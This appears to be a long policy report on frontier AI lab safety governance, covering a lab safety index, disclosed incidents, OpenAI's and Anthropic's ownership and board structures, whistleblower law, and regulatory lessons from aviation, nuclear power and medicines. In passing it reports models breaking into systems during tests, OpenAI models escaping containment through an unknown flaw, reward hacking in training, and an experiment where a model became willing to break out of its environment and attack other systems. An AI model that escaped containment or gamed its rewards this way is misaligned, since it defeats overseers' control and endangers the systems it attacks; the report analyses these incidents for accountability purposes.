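| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
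| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The risk assessment category, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests, comes closest to measuring competence. No company scored higher than a C+. The existential safety category covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and their research on how to control it.

Some of the institute's choices reflect its campaigning. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, and another records whether the company filled in the institute's survey. Neither measures how well a company manages risk. A critic might also object to grading companies on their plans for systems that do not yet exist. Leaving out the existential safety grade would raise Anthropic to a B- but would not change the order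 of the top three.

The grades are also less precise than they look. Reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in this edition, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

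A more serious weakness is that the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It also admits that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, so a company that publishes little may get a worse grade than its practice deserves. A grade may also be too high. Anthropic came top overall, but at least two of its four break-ins had already happened when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the reviewers knew about them.

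Testing models directly reduces this reliance on what companies say about themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index does not cover how companies work, so a lab could score well and still test its next model in an environment that nobody had checked.

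### The case for the labs

Much of the evidence against the labs comes from their own investigations. Anthropic searched its records and told victims about break-ins that the victims had missed. It later withdrew the explanation that was more favorable to its models. Few outsiders could have done this work, because it required the full test records, the ability to rerun the models and tools for inspecting their internal activity.

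Labs also learned from one another. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then urged other labs to search too. In September OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days once they are ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, and OpenAI itself decides which category each case falls into. Any employee can flag a case, and one who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

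Anthropic found and corrected some problems before they caused any public embarrassment. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to rebuild the system behind them.

This record deserves some credit, but it covers only the failures that labs found and chose to publish. The number of incidents a lab discloses depends on how hard it looked as well as how often it failed, so a lab that has disclosed none may be better run than Anthropic, or it may never have searched its records.

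### Haste, inexperience or difficulty

One way to judge why a lab failed is to ask what would have prevented the failure. Anthropic's April freeze is good evidence of haste. The company had been creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and during the freeze it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic found many of these faults once it took more time to look, so working more slowly would probably have prevented some of them. Commercial pressure may explain the hurry, though a lab without rivals could also create environments faster than it could check them.

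The open internet connection looks more like inexperience. Checking it required no new science, and Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Anthropic had been running cybersecurity tests only since February 2025, when the models were much weaker and a leak would have mattered less. It kept trusting the old arrangements after the models had become too capable for them. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, gave Axios a similar account of his company's incidents. He said that capabilities had grown faster than OpenAI expected, but that the company could also improve some things internally.

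More time or better habits might not have fixed the models' behaviour. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning but could not trace it to a single cause. In a related experiment, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model became willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. Removing flawed environments therefore seems to help, but Anthropic was already trying to do that when it built Mythos 5.

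OpenAI's models also escaped partly because containing them was hard, as they used a software flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI would like the safety documents it has proposed to become full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk. It acknowledges that making these as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

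Moving quickly makes the hard problems worse, because researchers need time to study a failure before the next model arrives. Anthropic published its fuller analysis of the Mythos 5 case almost seven weeks after finding the case, and by then it had two newer models that showed milder forms of the same behaviour.

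## Can ownership and board rules protect safety decisions from investors?

Frontier labs need more money than their founders have, so they sell shares to investors. Investors normally elect a company's directors and can replace any who keep delaying launches. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual ownership rules to limit this power. On paper, outside investors can no longer choose the directors of either lab. But there is very little public evidence that the rules have ever made a lab give up revenue for safety.

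### Public benefit corporations

Both companies are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

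Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a product for safety, because courts rarely second-guess a decision that could benefit shareholders in the long run. The special form mainly helps directors who want to put the public first when shareholders would clearly lose, but it does not oblige them to do so. A director meets the balancing duty if she is informed, has no conflict of interest, and makes a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A board could therefore consider a serious risk to the public, decide to launch the product anyway, and stay within the law.

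Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people whom a model might hurt cannot sue on this ground unless they own shares. In an unlisted company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing made such a lawsuit much easier to bring, though winning would still be hard. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, whereas 2% of the company would cost $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form does not make directors directly accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests.

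### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, but it capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in charge. Even Microsoft, the largest investor, had no right to elect directors.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The board had the legal right to refuse to reinstate him, but the company might have been left with no staff. Employees had money at stake too, because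 the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

An independent review later found that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The board was therefore probably not trying to stop a dangerous product, though people often describe the crisis as a safety board losing to commercial interests. The crisis still shows how little a board can do if it lacks information and allies. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. A board that learns about safety mainly from its chief executive has much the same problem as a regulator that learns about it mainly from the lab.

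Gioino describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who argue that directors appointed to protect a mission can end up harming it. They cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a precedent. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever faced boycotts and lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. It then overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

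Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed while the directors and several leading safety researchers left. But nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had never acted, and Fried counts only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but it could not do this freely because state attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

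The recapitalisation, a reorganisation of who owns the company, took place in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and kept the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions, including these:

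- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and at least one other Foundation director must also stay off it within a year.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or gives up its right to appoint directors.

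The rule about considering only the mission is much stricter than the usual balancing duty, but it applies only once someone has decided that an issue concerns safety. A launch date is both a commercial and a safety question, and managers have a reason to present it to the board as commercial.

The attorneys general can protect the Foundation's control of the company better than they can protect any particular safety decision. California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. It can also make OpenAI pay for outside experts, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, which do not include model releases. California's officials meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. If OpenAI cut a test short just before launching a model, the officials might not learn of it for months, and might then hear it from the people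 who made the decision.

Much therefore depends on the Foundation's directors, and nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two directors who do not sit on the company's board are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. Both can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Their appointments add expertise but do less for the Foundation's independence, because its wealth still depends on the value of its stake in the company.

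Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee intervenes. When the recapitalisation went through, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). There seems to be no public record of the committee halting a release since then.

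### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. Under the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees elected one of five directors, and this was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees also had a right to advance notice of some major decisions. The trust can now elect four of seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors.

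Anthropic's trust has the right to elect a majority of the company's board, but it can lack that majority when a seat is empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) pointed out in October that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break most ties. The trustees could have secured a majority at any time by filling the seat.

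The trustees also have no power to order a delay. Anthropic states in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise and can elect or remove directors, who can then overrule the managers, but this is a slow way to stop a launch. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

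Trustees also need to be able to recognise a dangerous decision. The four in office at the time of the listing came from global health, national security, economics (the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke) and physics. Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be good at noticing when managers are evasive, but to find a flaw in a test for biological weapons risk, they would need help from experts who do not report to those managers.

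In June 2026 Gioino reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried thought this made the arrangement workable, because trustees who might lose their positions would avoid a ruinous fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's. But it also makes the trust weakest when investors object most strongly, which is when the public would most need it. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

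### What the listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of stock, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| **N** | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
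| **F** | The seven founders, through one jointly held share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of seven directors |
| **E** | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares held one of those seats, so the change shifted power from them to the founders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". The founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

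This protects the founders from other shareholders, but they still have their own financial interest in the share price. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave them with about $4 billion each.

Anthropic's contracts also put it under commercial pressure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts these commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The listing and a private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, so Anthropic can pay the first year's bills even if a launch is late. After that it will need rapidly growing revenue, no matter who elects its board. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports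 that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, so suppliers can make a delay expensive even if they have no voting rights.

Outsiders did gain information from the listing. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, complained that the trust's terms were still secret. Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus four days later, but blacked out the revenue targets and many other commercial terms. As a listed company, it must also publish regular financial reports, and investors can sue over misleading statements. These duties exist to protect investors, so they cover an unfinished safety test only if it would matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares.

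The prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings may be sincere, but they also carry little legal risk for the company, because investors can hardly sue over a danger it disclosed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He says it also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its AI research. If Anthropic later paused that research for safety reasons, it would be stopping work that it had described to shareholders as essential.

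### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no comparable protection. It is a division of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company whose managers can overrule DeepMind's leaders on any launch. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure after Google bought it in 2014, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which it could do without any outside body's consent.

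In other ways DeepMind is less exposed to commercial pressure than its rivals. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half of its votes, so outside shareholders cannot easily force a launch there either. Advertising profits could also pay for a long delay that a company dependent on AI revenue might not survive. But those profits depend on Google Search, which chatbots threaten, so Alphabet has its own reasons to hurry.

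### Employees who report dangers

A board can act only on what it knows, and employees are often the first to know when a lab skips a test. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids labs from punishing certain employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the lab has broken the law. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

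SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on more general laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A lab also breaks the law if it violates the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, so an employee could report the violation without proving any danger. But this protection might not cover an employee who reported a breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic uses a different document to comply with SB 53.

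Anthropic's stock market listing gave its staff some extra protection under federal law, which bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That could cover a researcher who thinks her company has misled investors about a model's risks and reports it.

Employees' shares can also discourage them from speaking out. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares had made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements.

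Shares can affect judgement even without such a threat. They give safety staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but they can also reward staff for approving a risky launch. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of stock, an early launch would raise its value by 5%, and the launch adds a 1% risk of a disaster that would make it worthless. The launch would add $100,000 to the value of her shares and the added risk costs her about $20,000, so on average she gains about $80,000 by approving it. This calculation leaves out the deaths of strangers, and she cannot lose more than her shares are worth. A lab could reduce this conflict by paying safety staff mostly in cash.

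Anthropic's employees could have a formal say in overruling the trust. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same if the trustees' decision threatened the share price. Or they might side with the trustees, since many joined because of the company's mission. Employees who leave for a rival lose their Class E stock and the vote that comes with it, even if they quit in protest.

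### The record so far

Since 2023 there have been at least four occasions on which these structures could have changed a major decision:

- **OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023** lasted four days, and the independent review found that concerns about safety did not cause it.
- **OpenAI's restructuring in 2025** is the clearest success. The nonprofit's legal status gave two attorneys general the power to intervene, and OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control.
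- **Anthropic's weaker safety policy of February 2026** went ahead. Under the previous policy, the board had to consult the trust about changes, so the trustees either accepted this one or failed to stop it.
- **Anthropic's refusals in 2026**, when it restricted Claude Mythos and turned down the Pentagon's terms, put safety or principle ahead of revenue. Nothing public shows that the trust or the company's legal form forced its managers to do so.

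In the only clear success, state officials made a lab change its ownership plan. There is no public case of a trust or nonprofit board stopping the release of a model that managers wanted to launch.

Defenders can reply that a constraint may work without anyone using it. Suppose managers would gain 10 from releasing a risky model early and lose 30 if the board publicly blocked them. They would propose the release only if they thought the chance of being blocked was below 25%. If they thought it was 40%, they would not propose the release, and the board would never have to block it. Fried similarly expected the investors' power to end Anthropic's trust to restrain the trustees even if investors never used it.

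The reply is sound, but a board with no chance of blocking a release would also have no record of blocking one. Ben & Jerry's independent directors kept their disputes with Unilever private for two decades, so outsiders could not have known how much influence the directors had until 2021. OpenAI's crisis also gave managers reason to doubt that a board can outlast a revolt by staff and investors, so the threat of board action will deter them less.

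Board minutes could show whether managers dropped or delayed a launch because they expected directors to object. Outsiders who can't see the minutes can still check whether the people who hold a power are ready to use it. A trust that wanted managers to take its board majority seriously would have little reason to leave one of its four seats empty for months.

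## Why have regulators in aviation, nuclear power, medicines and oil succeeded or failed?

A government regulator might stop a risky launch that a lab's board does not. No country has regulated frontier AI long enough to show how well this works, but regulators of other dangerous industries have track records going back decades. The best of them employed their own experts, could get evidence that companies had not selected for them, and had little to lose by acting on it. How they were funded mattered less than critics often assume.

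| | Expertise | Access to information | Funding | Conflicting duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US aviation** (Federal Aviation Administration, FAA) | Strong but thinly spread | Good after accidents, poor on the 737 MAX's software | Mostly taxes on air travel | Promoted aviation until 1996 | Very few deaths per flight, but 346 in two 737 MAX crashes |
| **US nuclear power** (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC) | Strong | Inspectors based at every plant | Mostly fees from licence holders | None since 1975 | No meltdown since 1979 |
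| **Japanese nuclear power** (Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, NISA) | Weak | Relied on the utilities | Government budget | Belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Three meltdowns in 2011 |
| **US medicines** (Food and Drug Administration, FDA) | Strong | Companies hand over full trial data | Mostly company fees for human drugs | Must meet deadlines agreed with industry | Faster approvals, with a disputed effect on safety |
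| **US offshore oil** (Minerals Management Service, MMS) | Weak | Relied on the companies | Mostly Congress | Collected the government's oil revenue | 11 deaths and a huge oil spill in 2010 |

### Aviation and delegated certification

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, estimated that passengers worldwide had a one in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a plane between 1968 and 1977, and a one in 13.7 million chance between 2018 and 2022.

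Regulators can't take all the credit for safer flying, since engines and flight simulators also improved. But American aviation is unusually good at learning from mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and has no regulatory powers, so it can criticise the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), without criticising itself. Pilots can report their own errors in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them.

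The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it relies on delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's employees do safety checks on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to the company. The count comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

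The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. A MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. Everyone on board both planes died. On each flight, a faulty sensor showed that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

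### How the MCAS hazard rating escaped review

Manufacturers rate each possible failure of an aircraft system as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Under FAA guidance, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one should happen no more than about once in a billion, and never because a single part has failed. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major, which allowed the company to run the software on readings from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

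Boeing had based the rating partly on simulator tests, which the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but it did not simulate a sensor failure, which would also have set off other warnings. On the flights that crashed, the captain's control column was shaking and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. FAA guidance had allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it at once, but neither crew responded that way.

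Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, activated by mistake. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this in an internal document that it updated six times between 2015 and 2018, but it never told the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

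At a 2013 meeting, according to the notes, Boeing staff also agreed to describe the MCAS software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They worried that calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. Extra training would have been expensive for Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

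Boeing then made the software, MCAS, more powerful. The original version worked only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. On 30 March 2016 managers approved a version that also worked at lower speeds and could move it by 2.5 degrees. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed. The House Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign.

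Boeing tried the new version of MCAS in a simulator and left its hazard rating at "major". An international panel of aviation authorities later found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe how MCAS worked at low speeds. The FAA had kept the right to approve the main safety analyses covering MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of another in January 2017. When it delegated the second, it also rejected the current draft of that analysis because of errors. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

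Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times, including about the expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. This may well be true, but the international panel found that the information had reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments, so nobody there could see what it meant as a whole.

### Capture or ignorance at the FAA

The House Committee blamed regulatory capture. The 2013 notes are the kind of evidence of company intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for and rarely find. But they show Boeing's staff planning to avoid the FAA's attention, which the staff would hardly have needed to do if the agency already served their interests. The international panel thought that FAA engineers would probably have demanded a special review if they had understood the software. The Department of Transportation OIG (2021), the department's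 internal watchdog, also found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and learned the full content of Boeing's safety assessments only after the first crash.

Before the first crash, the FAA mostly failed on competence. Its conduct afterwards is harder to excuse. An FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on the software, and was the last civil aviation authority to ground the MAX after the second crash.

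Boeing's authorised representatives had knowledge that the FAA lacked. One of them asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But Boeing paid them, and 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey said they had felt undue pressure. Delegating the work gave the FAA access to Boeing's expertise but also exposed its oversight to Boeing's incentives. Delegation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the FAA also delegated heavily during the decades when flying became safer.

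Since the crashes, the FAA has taken back and later returned some of Boeing's powers, mainly the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly as it leaves the factory. Boeing lost this power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA capped production at 38 MAX jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026). From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the quality findings were comparable in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 it returned the power to Boeing in full.

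Regulators seldom compare a company's checks with their own like this before deciding whom to trust, and more should. But Boeing knew it was being tested, so it had reason to be especially careful during those eight months. The trial also covered production quality, whereas the fault in MCAS was in the design.

The FAA now does more of the work of approving designs itself. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open. One is to update the rule for reviewing new technology in old aircraft models, which let MCAS through without adequate review.

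### Nuclear power in the United States

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until Congress split the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, responsible only for safety. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners of American reactors founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO does not publish the grades, but it announces them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, and plants with poor grades pay more for insurance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that companies accepted this because another accident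 anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each owner had a strong interest in how carefully the others ran their plants.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) needed the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning assessment of its managers, and the company's top executives left. The average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one or fewer by the late 1990s. Some of this improvement is due to the NRC's own rules, and some to the money that owners lose when a reactor stops. Hausman's study of reactor sales illustrates this financial incentive.

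The NRC can also be swayed by an owner's finances. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that engineers could look for cracks. The owner wanted to keep the plant running, and the NRC allowed it to do so until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC did this even though it had the expertise to see the risk and no formal duty to promote nuclear power.

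The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recently become less independent. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, reorganise and cut staff. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its commissioners. Commissioners serve fixed terms so that they can make unpopular decisions, and those who expect dismissal will find it harder to refuse a licence that the White House wants. The 18-month limit will put more pressure on reviewers if experienced colleagues have left, though it is not reckless in itself.

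### Nuclear power in Japan

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, three of which melted down. The regulator, NISA, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA's officials often moved to other posts in the ministry before they could become experts.

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings and reported in 2012. The commission concluded that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In a passage quoted by Rappler, it blamed the organisations and the regulatory system "rather than issues relating to the competency of any specific individual".

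The commission found that by 2006 the regulator, NISA, and the company, TEPCO, knew that a tsunami higher than the Fukushima plant's grounds would cut off all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but did not force the company to act. In 2008 TEPCO's own calculations showed that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, well above what the plant could withstand. TEPCO reported this to NISA four days before the disaster.

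The United States and Japan had also treated long power failures differently. In 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to cope with a total loss of power for a set period. In the early 1990s Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, considered the same danger and asked the utilities to help draft the reasons for not regulating it. Japan had access to the relevant knowledge, so its failure was largely due to incentives. Stricter rules would have interrupted operations at profitable plants, helped residents who were suing to close them, and embarrassed officials who had promised that the plants were safe.

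A weak regulator did not make disaster certain. The Onagawa plant had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi, was closer to the epicentre and faced a tsunami of similar height, but it shut down safely because its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground. Even so, the public's safety should not have depended on how careful each utility was.

Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* compares Japanese nuclear regulation to "homework". The regulator set tasks, the operator completed them, and everyone treated a pass as proof of safety. American nuclear rules set an objective, preventing harm to residents, and leave more of the method to the operator. The homework mentality also appeared at the FAA. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review of how the agency had certified the 737 MAX's MCAS software and found gaps in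 what Boeing had told them but no "noncompliances".

In September 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with a more independent one outside the economy ministry. But accident investigators also have interests. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four investigations and notes that each investigating body expected the others' results to be biased.

### Medicines, deadlines and the cost of caution

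The FDA has more technical capacity than most regulators. Its doctors, chemists and statisticians receive detailed data from a company's trials and can rerun the analysis, so they don't have to accept the company's summary. The FDA owes its reputation for caution largely to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who refused in 1960 and 1961 to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

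The economist Sam Peltzman argued that patients had lost far more from the drugs this caution delayed or prevented than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he calculated that companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the 1962 law and about 16 a year afterwards. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of the decline.

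Peltzman's wider point still holds despite this criticism. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden fault and would kill 4,000 people before anyone withdrew it. Another year of testing would reveal the fault. On average, that year would prevent 200 deaths from the drug (5% of 4,000), but 950 people whom the drug would have saved would die waiting for it (95% of 1,000). Yet an official who approves a deadly drug may face a congressional hearing, while the relatives of people who died waiting will rarely know whom to blame. A regulator's incentives can therefore make it too cautious, even if no company has influenced it.

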